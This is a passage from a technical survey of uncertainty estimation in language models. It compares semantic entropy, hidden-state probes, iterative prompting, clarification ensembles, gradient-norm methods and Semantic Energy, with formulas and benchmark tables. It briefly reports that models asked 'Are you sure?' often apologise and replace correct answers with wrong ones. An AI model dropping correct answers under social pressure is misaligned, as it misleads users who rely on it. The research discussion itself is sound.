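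The probes had an advantage over semantic entropy because they were trained on questions from the same collection, with the true epistemic uncertainty as their target, while semantic entropy had no training. But with three-fold cross-validation, each MAQA probe was trained on only about 312 questions, very few for a hidden state with thousands of dimensions. Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on far more text, with labels from a larger model, and those probes separated the two kinds of uncertainty well in balanced tests. The MAQA results show that the distinction isn't easy to learn from hidden states with a few hundred examples, but they don't establish that the information is missing.

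### Asking for every answer at once

Yang and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion with the original MAQA questions. They found that entropy and consistency remain useful when a question has several answers. Their collection has 2,042 such questions, covering general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. They measured consistency as the average agreement between pairs among five responses to each question.

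On general knowledge, consistency had an average AUROC of 0.810 for questions with one answer and 0.788 for questions with several. The AUROC for the entropy of each answer's first token fell further, from 0.749 to 0.682. The model's probability was more spread out when a question had several valid answers. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the highest probability of a correct answer fell by about 0.01 for each additional valid answer, while the combined probability of the top five hardly changed.

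The main difference from the later experiment is that these models had to list all the answers in one response. A model that knows the components of the fire triangle lists heat, fuel and oxygen every time, so its responses agree even though the question has three answers. A model that doesn't know them guesses, and its lists vary. Asking for the full list therefore removes most of the variation that doesn't reflect uncertainty.

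The two studies also have different prediction targets. Yang and colleagues check whether the listed answers are correct and don't penalize mentioning oxygen more often than Wikipedia does.

*Why Don't You Know?* helps separate these explanations because it asks for one answer and still uses correctness as the target. It takes questions from MAQA and writes each in three versions. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third leaves out a detail needed to answer. After human checks, 539 sets of three remained. The versions in each set share a subject, so differences in subject can't explain differences between the versions.

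In the version of the study limited to three open-weight models, semantic entropy worked about as well on two of them when questions had several acceptable answers. Its prediction rejection ratio, the study's measure of how well a score picks answers to discard, went from 0.611 to 0.640 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.533 to 0.530 on Qwen2.5-14B, but dropped from 0.605 to 0.484 on Gemma 3 12B. The ratio for semantic density fell by about 0.2 on Llama and Gemma and rose slightly on Qwen.

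The table compares averages from the three studies. The measures differ, so only the change within each row is informative.

| Study | The model gives | The score should predict | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomov and colleagues, semantic entropy | One answer | Distance from the true distribution | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Yang and colleagues, consistency | All answers | Correctness | 0.81 | 0.79 |
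| *Why Don't You Know?*, semantic entropy | One answer | Correctness | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The large drop appears only when the target is the true distribution. If any true answer counts as correct, semantic entropy still gives false alarms when a model alternates between true answers, but chat models seem to do this too rarely to ruin the ranking. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the first includes base models and takes its single-answer questions from a different collection. Still, questions with several valid answers are less of a problem for detecting false answers than the first row suggests.

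Questions with a missing detail are harder. When asked a question such as "When was that building constructed?", the three models almost always picked an interpretation and answered it. Llama requested clarification or declined in 3.5 percent of cases, Qwen in 0.7 percent and Gemma never. If a model picks the same interpretation every time, its samples agree even though the question is incomplete. On a mixture of complete and incomplete questions, semantic entropy scored 0.391 on Qwen, while asking the model how likely its answer was to be correct scored 0.556. Other methods clarify the question before sampling, though *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) reports that the ambiguities in AmbigQA are often implicit and hard for a model to find.

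### Detecting ambiguity from hidden states

If a system could recognize ambiguous questions, it could take the ambiguity into account when interpreting its uncertainty scores. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested which signals identify such questions. On AmbigQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden state of the last generated token predicted whether a question was ambiguous with an AUROC of 0.71 at the final layer and 0.73 at a middle layer. Six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and SAR, reached only 0.54 or 0.55. Results were similar for four other models.

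The comparison appears to clearly favor hidden states, though only the hidden-state method was trained. The researchers reduced each hidden state to 128 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to them, but they ranked the questions by each uncertainty score separately. A fair test would train a classifier on all the uncertainty scores together.

The paper's ambiguity classifier may provide such a test. It reached 0.723 on AmbigQA with the same model, about as high as the hidden states did. One passage describes the classifier's input as the uncertainty scores alone, but others suggest that it also includes hidden states. If the classifier used only the scores, training accounts for nearly the whole gap.

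On TriviaQA the advantage disappeared. With Llama, hidden states reached 0.54 and 0.56, and the uncertainty scores reached 0.56 or 0.57. This may be partly due to the labels, because a language model decided which TriviaQA questions were underspecified, whereas people had labeled AmbigQA. The AmbigQA classifier may also have relied on topics or phrasings common among that collection's ambiguous questions.

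### Does knowing about ambiguity improve error prediction?

Staliūnaitė and colleagues then used the predicted ambiguity to improve error prediction. One of their methods trains two small networks to predict errors from uncertainty scores, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones. It weights their outputs by the predicted probability that the question is ambiguous. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3-14B. "Labels" means the method used the dataset's ambiguity labels instead of this predicted probability.

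| Dataset | Uncertainty scores used | No ambiguity signal | Predicted ambiguity | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA | All six | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | Iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA | All six | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Modeling ambiguity improved the results in every row, by about 0.1 for semantic entropy and by 0.01 to 0.02 with all six scores. A second method, which adjusts the error score by the predicted ambiguity, raised the result in the last row to 0.813. With Llama-3.1-8B and all six scores, the two-network method added only 0.001 on each dataset.

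Oddly, predicted ambiguity often worked better than the labels it was trained to reproduce. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. There may be another explanation, because in the row for iterative prompting, labels didn't help at all, while predicted ambiguity nearly tripled the result. The ambiguity classifier used several uncertainty scores, so its output probably gave the error predictor information about the answer's reliability that iterative prompting lacked. The columns with labels are therefore a better guide to what ambiguity itself contributes. In those columns, the gains are about 0.02 to 0.05 on AmbigQA and at most 0.03 on TriviaQA.

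An example from the paper raises the same suspicion. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, 256 and 21 (the level after which difficulty stops increasing). The error predictor, using semantic entropy alone, gave the model's correct answer a 73.8 percent chance of being wrong. Adding predicted ambiguity lowered this to 0.0 percent. Yet the classifier had given the question only a 0.53 probability of being ambiguous, compared with 0.44 for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

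The largest gains came from a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, where labels raised the ratio for all six scores from 0.499 to 0.967. There, both "yes" and "no" count as correct whenever the question is ambiguous, so labeling a question as ambiguous also reveals that either answer will be graded correct.

### What the competing answers say

Reading the sampled answers can show why they differ, as reading competing tokens can. A reader who knows the films can see that Tobey Maguire, Andrew Garfield and Tom Holland are all correct answers to "Who played Spiderman?". If the samples instead give four different birth years for one person, at most one can be right.

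Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, used a second language model in place of the reader to judge whether disagreement among several responses from the first model comes from an unclear question, missing knowledge or both. When knowledge is missing, the second model also names the missing fact or concept. They tested the method on AmbigQA and on two collections of exam-style questions, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Pro. They report that on physics and chemistry questions the second model could identify the specific knowledge the first lacked.

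This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, since the second model uses the content of the answers and its own knowledge of the subject. That knowledge also limits what we can conclude about sampling from the result, because a second model that already knows how many actors have played Spiderman could recognize the ambiguity from the question alone. The samples help most when they include an interpretation the second model wouldn't have considered, or reveal a particular mistake.

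Language models can also misjudge why an answer is uncertain. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025), models had to decide whether to consult the user, search for documents or reason further, and they often misidentified the source of the uncertainty. Weaker models in particular tended to attribute it to an ambiguous question when the documents they had been given were insufficient. A system that relied on such judgments would ask users for clarification when it should be searching for more information.

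### Tasks with exact probabilities

All these experiments depend on an estimate of the truth, whether from Wikipedia counts, human labels or a larger model. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by constructing its own tasks. Each simulated world has hidden factors with known probabilities and a fixed rule that turns them into an outcome. A memo describes only some of the factors. One can then calculate the exact probability of each outcome, given the memo, by adding up the cases that fit it.

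One memo describes a theoretical paper under peer review, with sound arguments and a topic of narrow interest, whose probability of acceptance is 0.860. Another describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow, whose probability of default is 0.123. A third kind is about whether an AI system has hidden confidential information in a file name. The models also receive labeled examples, 25 in the main comparison, and can try to learn from them how outcomes depend on the memos.

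Dai and colleagues score each reported probability by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact one, the same quantity that Tomov and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty. This divergence is the part of the prediction loss that a better model could avoid. The objection about "Elsa" doesn't apply to these tasks, because a model that reports 1.0 for an outcome with a probability of 0.860 is overconfident.

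Exact probabilities also show a weakness of calibration as a test. Suppose half the memos have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. A model that reports 0.5 for every memo is perfectly calibrated, since half the outcomes occur, even though it uses no information from the memos. Calibration alone wouldn't reveal this, but the average divergence of 0.368 from the true probabilities does.

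Of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities on peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 came closest on the other two tasks. Eight were "decision models", built to return a probability for a decision, and these mostly offered the best accuracy for their price. More labeled examples brought the estimates of one decision model, Jev, closer to the true probabilities on peer review and credit risk but made little difference on the hidden-information task. Where the extra examples helped, they reduced epistemic uncertainty in the textbook sense but not the uncertainty due to the omitted factors.

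The benchmark scores only the probabilities that models report. Running semantic entropy and hidden-state probes on the same memos would test both signals against known values of each kind of uncertainty. The tasks can be set up so that a 50/50 split is right for one memo and wrong for another.

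## Changing the prompt or the parameters to isolate missing knowledge

Missing knowledge and an open question can produce the same distribution of answers, so drawing more samples from one model and one prompt can't distinguish them. Checking calibration can't either, because a calibrated model can still average over cases that it can't tell apart. Johnson and colleagues point out that data with one answer per question generally can't show how close a model is to the truth without an assumption about the truth. Tomov and colleagues, for example, use the assumption that each question has only one right answer to connect high entropy with missing knowledge in their theorems.

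Another approach is to change something and observe how the answers respond. For any quantity $W$ that can vary, the entropy of the averaged answer distribution splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; W \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_W\, H(Y \mid x, W)$$

If $W$ is the parameters, this is the entropy decomposition of Depeweg and colleagues. The equation holds for any $W$, but the meaning of its two terms depends on $W$.

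| Method | What varies ($W$) | Label for $I(Y; W \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | The parameters | Epistemic |
| Iterative prompting | An earlier answer in the prompt | Epistemic |
| Input clarification | The interpretation of the question | Aleatoric |

### Iterative prompting

Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting in 2024. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) describes its steps. The method samples several answers, adds each one to the original prompt, and recomputes the answers' probabilities. It then merges answers with the same meaning and calculates the mutual information between the first answer and the second. The hint test of Ahdritz and colleagues applies a similar idea to single tokens.

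Suppose a model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each. After seeing either answer in the prompt, it repeats that answer with probability 0.9. The pairs AA and BB then have probability 0.45 each, and AB and BA have 0.05 each. If the two answers were independent, every pair would have probability 0.25. The mutual information compares the two sets of probabilities:

$$I = 2 \cdot 0.45 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 2 \cdot 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.368$$

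If the model ignored the earlier answer, all four pairs would have probability 0.25, and the mutual information would be 0.

The method assumes that right answers to the same question are independent. One expert's choice of "Elsa" as a princess in *Frozen* shouldn't affect another expert's choice. Let $Q$ be the model's distribution over pairs, with $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ its distributions for the first and second answers, and let $p^*$ be the true distribution. Independence means that the true distribution over pairs is the product $p^* \otimes p^*$, and the model's distance from it is

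$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p^* \otimes p^*) = I_Q(Y_1; Y_2) + \mathrm{KL}(Q_1 \,\|\, p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(Q_2 \,\|\, p^*)$$

The last two terms can't be negative, so the mutual information is a lower bound on the distance. A high value proves that the model's distribution over pairs is wrong. The distribution can also be wrong when the value is low. For example, a model that always gives the same false answer has a mutual information of 0.

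For a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mutual information between two answers is also related to the mutual information between an answer and the parameters. In the "kichwa" example with parameter settings of 0.9 and 0.1, seeing the answer "head" once raises the probability of "head" from 0.5 to 0.82. The mutual information is 0.222 between the two answers and 0.368 between an answer and the parameters. The first is smaller because seeing one answer gives only part of the information that knowing the right parameter setting would give.

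### When the model copies

The lower bound applies to the distribution over pairs, so it doesn't prove that the model lacked knowledge before it saw an answer. Suppose A and B are equally good answers, so that the model's original 50/50 split is right. The mutual information is still 0.368 if the model copies the answer in the prompt 90 percent of the time, or if it switches to the other answer 90 percent of the time. To interpret this value as missing knowledge, we have to assume that an earlier answer influences the model only when the model doesn't know the true distribution.

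Language models often violate this assumption. In a *Pigeonholing* (2026) test with 50 responses to each of 50 multiple-choice questions, the entropy of the models' choices fell when the prompt included answers, whether correct or incorrect. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), misleading context caused three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to replace correct answers with wrong ones while their measured uncertainty stayed low.

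Copying doesn't affect iterative prompting when every sample agrees, because the method only shows the model its own answers. It can affect the results when the samples differ, including on the open questions that the method is meant to identify.

Repeating an answer many times doesn't solve the problem. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that repeat the same answer. Some predictions changed almost immediately, some only after many repetitions, and others never. Under certain assumptions about the model, including an unlimited context window, they proved that its next-token probabilities approach a fixed limit as the number of repetitions grows, because attention takes a weighted average over the prompt and each additional copy changes that average less. The limit depends on both the question and the model. They didn't test whether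 resistance to repetition indicates knowledge.

The wording of the second prompt can also change the model's answer. *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (2024) also uses the name "iterative prompting", but for a different procedure that repeatedly asks the model "Are you sure?" The model often apologized and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Experiments with iterative prompting

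Sharma and David adapted the method to computer programs. They sampled five programs for each problem and grouped those that behaved the same way. They measured how each uncertainty score correlated with the share of tests that the model's top-ranked program passed. A useful score should have a strong negative correlation. On the easy problems, the correlations for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct were −0.56 for semantic entropy and −0.22 for mutual information. For CodeGen-6B, a smaller model trained to write Python, they were −0.24 and −0.17.

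They suggest that mutual information did worse because the problems were unambiguous. With no aleatoric uncertainty to remove, all of the entropy reflects missing knowledge, and mutual information measures only part of it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found that iterative prompting by itself did much worse than semantic entropy on TriviaQA. TriviaQA questions usually have one right answer too, so neither result is a fair test of the method's main purpose.

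### Clarifying the question

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues) varies the interpretation of the question. A language model writes several clarifications, such as "'This country' refers to the US" for a question about the president of "this country". The answering model then answers each clarified version. The method counts disagreement between the answers to different versions as aleatoric uncertainty, and the average entropy of the answers to each version as epistemic uncertainty.

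Suppose the question "Who played Spiderman?" has two equally likely clarifications, one specifying the 2002 film with Tobey Maguire and the other the 2012 film with Andrew Garfield.

| Answers to the two clarified questions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the right actor | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| The right actor 90 percent of the time, otherwise the other actor | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
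| Each actor half the time, whichever film it is | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The numbers are the same as in the "kichwa" example, but the labels are reversed. An ensemble of models measures disagreement about the answer to one question, while an ensemble of clarifications measures how much the answer changes with the question.

The epistemic label is correct only if all aleatoric uncertainty comes from unclear wording, an assumption Hou and colleagues state. "Name one princess in *Frozen*" is clear but has two right answers. Clarification can't remove the variation between them, so the method counts that variation as missing knowledge. The method can also misclassify missing knowledge as ambiguity, because a clarification that contains a clue to the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about a fact.

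Hou and colleagues also tried to imitate an ensemble of models by giving ChatGPT different sets of example questions and answers. On AmbigQA, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were hardly higher for ambiguous questions than for unambiguous ones, so changing the prompt doesn't necessarily substitute for changing the parameters.

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keep the clarifications but replace groups of answers with graded similarity. They prove that the decomposition works for any concave measure of uncertainty, meaning one for which mixing distributions never lowers the uncertainty below the average of the parts. They then use von Neumann entropy, as in kernel language entropy. The method samples $n$ clarifications and $m$ answers to each. If $K$ is the similarity matrix for all $nm$ answers and $K_i$ is the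 matrix for the answers to clarification $i$, the aleatoric part is

$$H_{\mathrm{VN}}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{nm}K\right) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_{\mathrm{VN}}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{m}K_i\right)$$

If two clarifications each produce a single answer every time, and the two answers have a similarity of 0.5, the entropy within each clarification is 0. The aleatoric part is then the kernel language entropy of the two answers, 0.56. Five clarifications with ten answers each would require 50 samples for one question.

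Walha and colleagues report that their method estimates aleatoric and total uncertainty better than competing methods. It uses graded similarities but still relies on the assumption about the source of aleatoric uncertainty, so the remaining entropy can come from a clear question with several right answers.

### Ambiguity that depends on the model

A model may not know every interpretation of a question. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Tang and colleagues call the number of right answers, here two, the question's world ambiguity, which doesn't depend on what the model knows. Model ambiguity counts only the right answers that the model can give, so it is 1 for a model that knows only the 2016 film.

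Even if the model answers "Scarlett Johansson" in every sample, the question may still be ambiguous. Specifying the 1967 film might reveal missing knowledge that sampling the original question would never show.

Tang and colleagues estimate model ambiguity with CircleClar, which repeatedly prompts the model to list all plausible answers. For each candidate, the model writes a clarified question meant to lead to that answer, then answers the clarified question several times. The method keeps the candidate if it is the most frequent answer and appears often enough. A system can then ask the user to clarify if several candidates remain, answer if one remains, and abstain if none do.

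CircleClar recovered the set of answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Some of these used questions that the model had to turn into database queries. Larger models had learned more of the valid answers, but even the strongest had learned far fewer than existed. The method checks whether a model returns to the same answer, so a false answer that the model gives consistently can pass. A clarification that reveals the answer could also make the check too easy to pass.

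### Estimating parameter uncertainty without an ensemble

Training several large language models to measure their disagreement is expensive. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* instead estimates how much an answer's probability would change if one model's parameters changed slightly. Let $p$ be that probability and $g$ its gradient, which lists how quickly $p$ changes with each parameter. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the plausible parameter settings, then

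$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p) \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g \approx \sigma^2 \|g\|^2$$

The second step, the isotropic approximation, assumes that every parameter has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that the parameters vary independently. Although $\sigma^2$ is unknown, it is the same for every question, so it doesn't affect how the method ranks one model's answers. The aleatoric estimate is $p(1-p)$.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient is $(0.3, 0.4)$. If both parameters have a variance of 0.01, the estimated variance of $p$ is 0.0025. If the second parameter's variance is really 0.0001, the correct value is about 0.0009.

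One could estimate $\Sigma$ from data, but the training data of most language models aren't available, and other text can bias the result. In an experiment with a classifier of newsgroup posts, covariance estimates from posts on one subject made the classifier's predictions on that subject look too certain. Equal variances gave a ranking closer to the one from all the training data (rank correlation 0.979) than estimates from one subject did (0.920 to 0.962).

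The approximation also correlated with more exact calculations on small artificial classification problems (rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.99). The largest network in these checks had about 100 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in language models.

On question answering, the results were weak. The table shows AUROC for predicting errors, averaged over four language models.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
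|---|---|---|
| Epistemic estimate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both estimates combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Semantic entropy has done much better on TriviaQA in other studies, so its score here is a poor basis for comparison. According to the paper, the epistemic estimate got its result on TriviaQA because factual errors don't necessarily coincide with disagreement between plausible parameter settings.

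The formula provides another explanation. With two possible answers, the gradient of $p$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between their scores. The epistemic estimate therefore contains the factor $[p(1-p)]^2$, which is 0.0625 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$, so a confident answer almost always gets a low estimate. In the "1 and 0" row of the "kichwa" example, the true epistemic variance is 0.25, but the approximation gives 0 at either parameter setting. The approximation measures small changes around one setting, so it can't detect a distant setting that gives the opposite answer with equal certainty.

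### Uncertainty during reasoning

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, apply the approximation to reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer. At every token, they compute the squared gradient norm, $p(1-p)$ and entropy for both the next token and the final answer that the model eventually gives. They summarize each of the six sequences with five numbers: its average near the beginning, in the middle and near the end, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. They then train a logistic regression to predict from these numbers whether the final answer is correct.

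The experiments used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and ProntoQA (logic problems). The table compares the AUROC of two measures for the next token with the AUROC of all 30 numbers.

| Model | GSM8K: entropy | GSM8K: gradient norm | GSM8K: all | ProntoQA: entropy | ProntoQA: gradient norm | ProntoQA: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.717 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.811 | 0.712 | 0.799 |
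| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.684 | 0.757 | 0.758 | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.788 | 0.738 | 0.807 | 0.544 | 0.517 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 0.703 | 0.736 | 0.786 | 0.664 | 0.504 | 0.672 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.723 | 0.549 | 0.727 | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.657 |

The gradient norm predicted errors better than entropy for three models on GSM8K, but for none on ProntoQA. On GSM8K, the first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of up to 0.801, so a system could sometimes stop a failing trace early.

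Most measures were higher in traces that led to wrong answers, and they usually fell less as the trace continued. But the gradient norm for the final answer was lower when that answer was wrong. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the model takes steps with little support in its training data but arrives at a wrong answer with more support. This interpretation is doubtful because, as the paper on the isotropic approximation itself notes, epistemic uncertainty depends on the range of plausible parameter settings, not just on distance from the training data. The experiment also didn't compare the answers with the training data.

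The cause of a model's uncertainty is hard to determine. One problem given to Qwen 3 asks how much more likely one event is than another, when their probabilities are 50 and 25 percent. The model considered both the difference and the ratio. In the trace that ended with the wrong answer of 200 percent, uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times its local average when the model chose the ratio. That peak helps locate the error, but it occurs at an ambiguous phrase, so it doesn't necessarily indicate missing knowledge.

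### Looking beyond parameters

In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) argue that epistemic uncertainty should include any uncertainty that an available experiment could reduce. An experiment can be asking the user a question, searching for documents or changing the model. They measure the reducible uncertainty by the expected information gain, $I(Y; C \mid x)$, where $C$ is what the experiment would reveal.

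When $C$ is a clarification, Hou and colleagues call this quantity aleatoric. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, while the user can remove this uncertainty by explaining what they meant. They propose calling the same quantity epistemic.

| Source of uncertainty | Available experiment | Usual label | Label under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
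| Unclear question | Ask the user | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Missing fact | Search for it | Epistemic | Epistemic |
| Missing fact | None | Epistemic | Effectively aleatoric |
| Fair coin flip | None | Aleatoric | Aleatoric |

The proposal makes it easier for a system to choose an action. If a model knows every Spiderman actor but not which film the user means, asking about the film could reduce the entropy from 0.693 to 0, while looking up the cast lists would not reduce it at all. The system could not tell which action to prefer from a high uncertainty score alone.

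A system must estimate the information gain before it acts, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that a language model can simulate the possible contexts. Simulating them has the same weakness as iterative prompting. If a simulated document mentions one of several right answers, the model may copy it, which would make the estimated gain too high.

Defining epistemic uncertainty by parameters alone has other problems. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) considers models in which different parameters compute the same function. If a prediction depends only on the product of two parameters, and the data show that the product is 6, the parameters could be 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. The parameters remain uncertain even though every prediction is known. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) instead defines epistemic uncertainty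 through answers that the model hasn't yet observed. This uncertainty would disappear if the model observed unlimited answers from the same source.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes defining epistemic uncertainty as reducible uncertainty. It constructs a case in which the mutual information usually called epistemic stays above zero no matter how much data the learner receives. A more ordinary example is a birth date whose only record has burned. A model that guesses the date lacks a fact that no search can recover. The proposal would classify this uncertainty as effectively aleatoric, even though a user deciding whether to trust the answer needs to know that it is a guess.

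## Repeated wrong answers: when samples agree and are mistaken

Semantic entropy is zero when every sample gives the same wrong answer, as LLaMA-7B's samples did when it was asked about the Stanley Cup. It is also zero when every sample gives the same right answer, and no formula that uses only differences in meaning can distinguish the two cases. But the responses' hidden states and token probabilities might differ between a fact and a repeated mistake.

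### How often models repeat an error

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare a model's greedy answer with 15 samples drawn at temperature 0.5. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as that answer, according to the two-way entailment test used for semantic entropy. If even one sample differs in meaning, they call the error inconsistent.

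Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on TriviaQA and SciQ. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

Agreement among samples can be weak evidence that an answer is right. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined questions on which all of a model's samples had the same meaning. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 44 percent of these questions in a Chinese dataset of short factual questions and on 25 percent in TriviaQA. ERNIE-21B-A3B, a larger model from Baidu, was wrong on 23 and 14 percent, respectively.

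A self-consistent error doesn't imply that the model is certain. Suppose each answer is a single token, and at temperature 1 a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right answer 0.2. The chance that 15 samples are all wrong is $0.8^{15}$, or about 0.04. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and the chance that all 15 samples are wrong rises to 0.40. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would probably look inconsistent at temperature 1.

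### How far each kind of detector falls

Tan and colleagues built one test set in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error and another in which every wrong answer was inconsistent. The two sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The table shows AUROC averaged over SciQ, TriviaQA and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The probe is a small neural network that takes the hidden state of the answer's last token as input.

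| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.909 | 0.807 |

Semantic entropy falls from nearly the best score to below chance. If every wrong answer has zero entropy and 20 percent of the right answers have some variation, the right answers look more uncertain than the wrong ones, and AUROC is 0.40.

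Probes on hidden states do better, and even the one trained on the other dataset is well above chance on errors that semantic entropy can't detect at all. But Tan and colleagues trained the probes on sets in which every error was self-consistent, which gave them an advantage they wouldn't have in ordinary use. A probe trained on a natural mixture of errors might rely more on signs of hesitation, which self-consistent errors mostly lack.

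### Repeated and changing errors across random seeds

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether repeated errors remain harder to detect when the detector sees only one response. The researchers drew three answers to each question, changing only the random seed, and examined the questions on which all three were wrong. They called an error a "Ghost" if at least two answers agreed and "Flickering" if all three differed. In one Ghost error, a model said three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. In a Flickering error, the same model credited *The Mission* to James Horner and The Doors in separate answers, but never to its actual composer, Ennio Morricone.

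The single-response test used two diffusion language models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. These models start with a response made up of blanks and fill it in over many steps (128 here) instead of writing from left to right. Darshan and colleagues recorded when each answer token became final and how confident the model was in it before and at that moment. They then used logistic regression to predict errors from 21 such measurements.

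| Model and dataset | Agreement, repeated errors | Agreement, changing errors | One response, repeated errors | One response, changing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.631 | 0.737 |
| LLaDA, HotpotQA | 0.479 | 0.900 | 0.598 | 0.721 |
| LLaDA, PopQA | 0.521 | 0.917 | 0.794 | 0.886 |
| Dream, TriviaQA | 0.511 | 0.881 | 0.602 | 0.637 |
| Dream, HotpotQA | 0.340 | 0.796 | 0.626 | 0.699 |
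| Dream, PopQA | 0.443 | 0.795 | 0.645 | 0.808 |

The agreement columns are circular, as Darshan and colleagues acknowledge, because agreement also determines which errors count as repeated. They tried to avoid this by keeping the groups fixed and measuring how much the full responses differed in wording or in meaning. Repeated errors were still harder to detect, with an AUROC 0.08 to 0.29 lower. In a stricter check, they used nine of LLaDA's responses to form the groups and nine others to compute the scores. The difference remained on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but nearly disappeared on PopQA.

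The single-response scores avoid the circularity. They detect repeated errors better than agreement does, but are still worse on repeated errors than on changing ones. On Dream, with just 200 questions per dataset, this difference was statistically significant only on PopQA.

These results may not apply to ordinary left-to-right language models, which fix each token as soon as they draw it and so have no comparable record of confidence before a token becomes final. The study tested two such models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but only with methods that compare several responses. Agreement between responses also failed to detect these models' repeated errors, with AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.55.

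Some of the "errors" are also debatable. When asked for the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama replied three times that several cathedrals have that name and that it couldn't tell which one the question meant. This counts as a repeated error in the study because the reference answer is "Greek Orthodox".

### Semantic Energy and the scores before normalization

Ma and colleagues try to recover information that the softmax discards when it turns a model's raw scores for the next token, called logits, into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 2 and 1 give two tokens probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Ma and colleagues suggest that high logits indicate that training covered the subject well. If so, the lower pair of scores should be a warning sign.

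Semantic Energy groups $n$ sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The energy of a token is the negative of its logit. If $z(y_t)$ is the logit of the token chosen at position $t$, an answer $y$ with $L$ tokens has the energy

$$E(y) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} z(y_t)$$

and the uncertainty of a group $C$ is

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y \in C} E(y)$$

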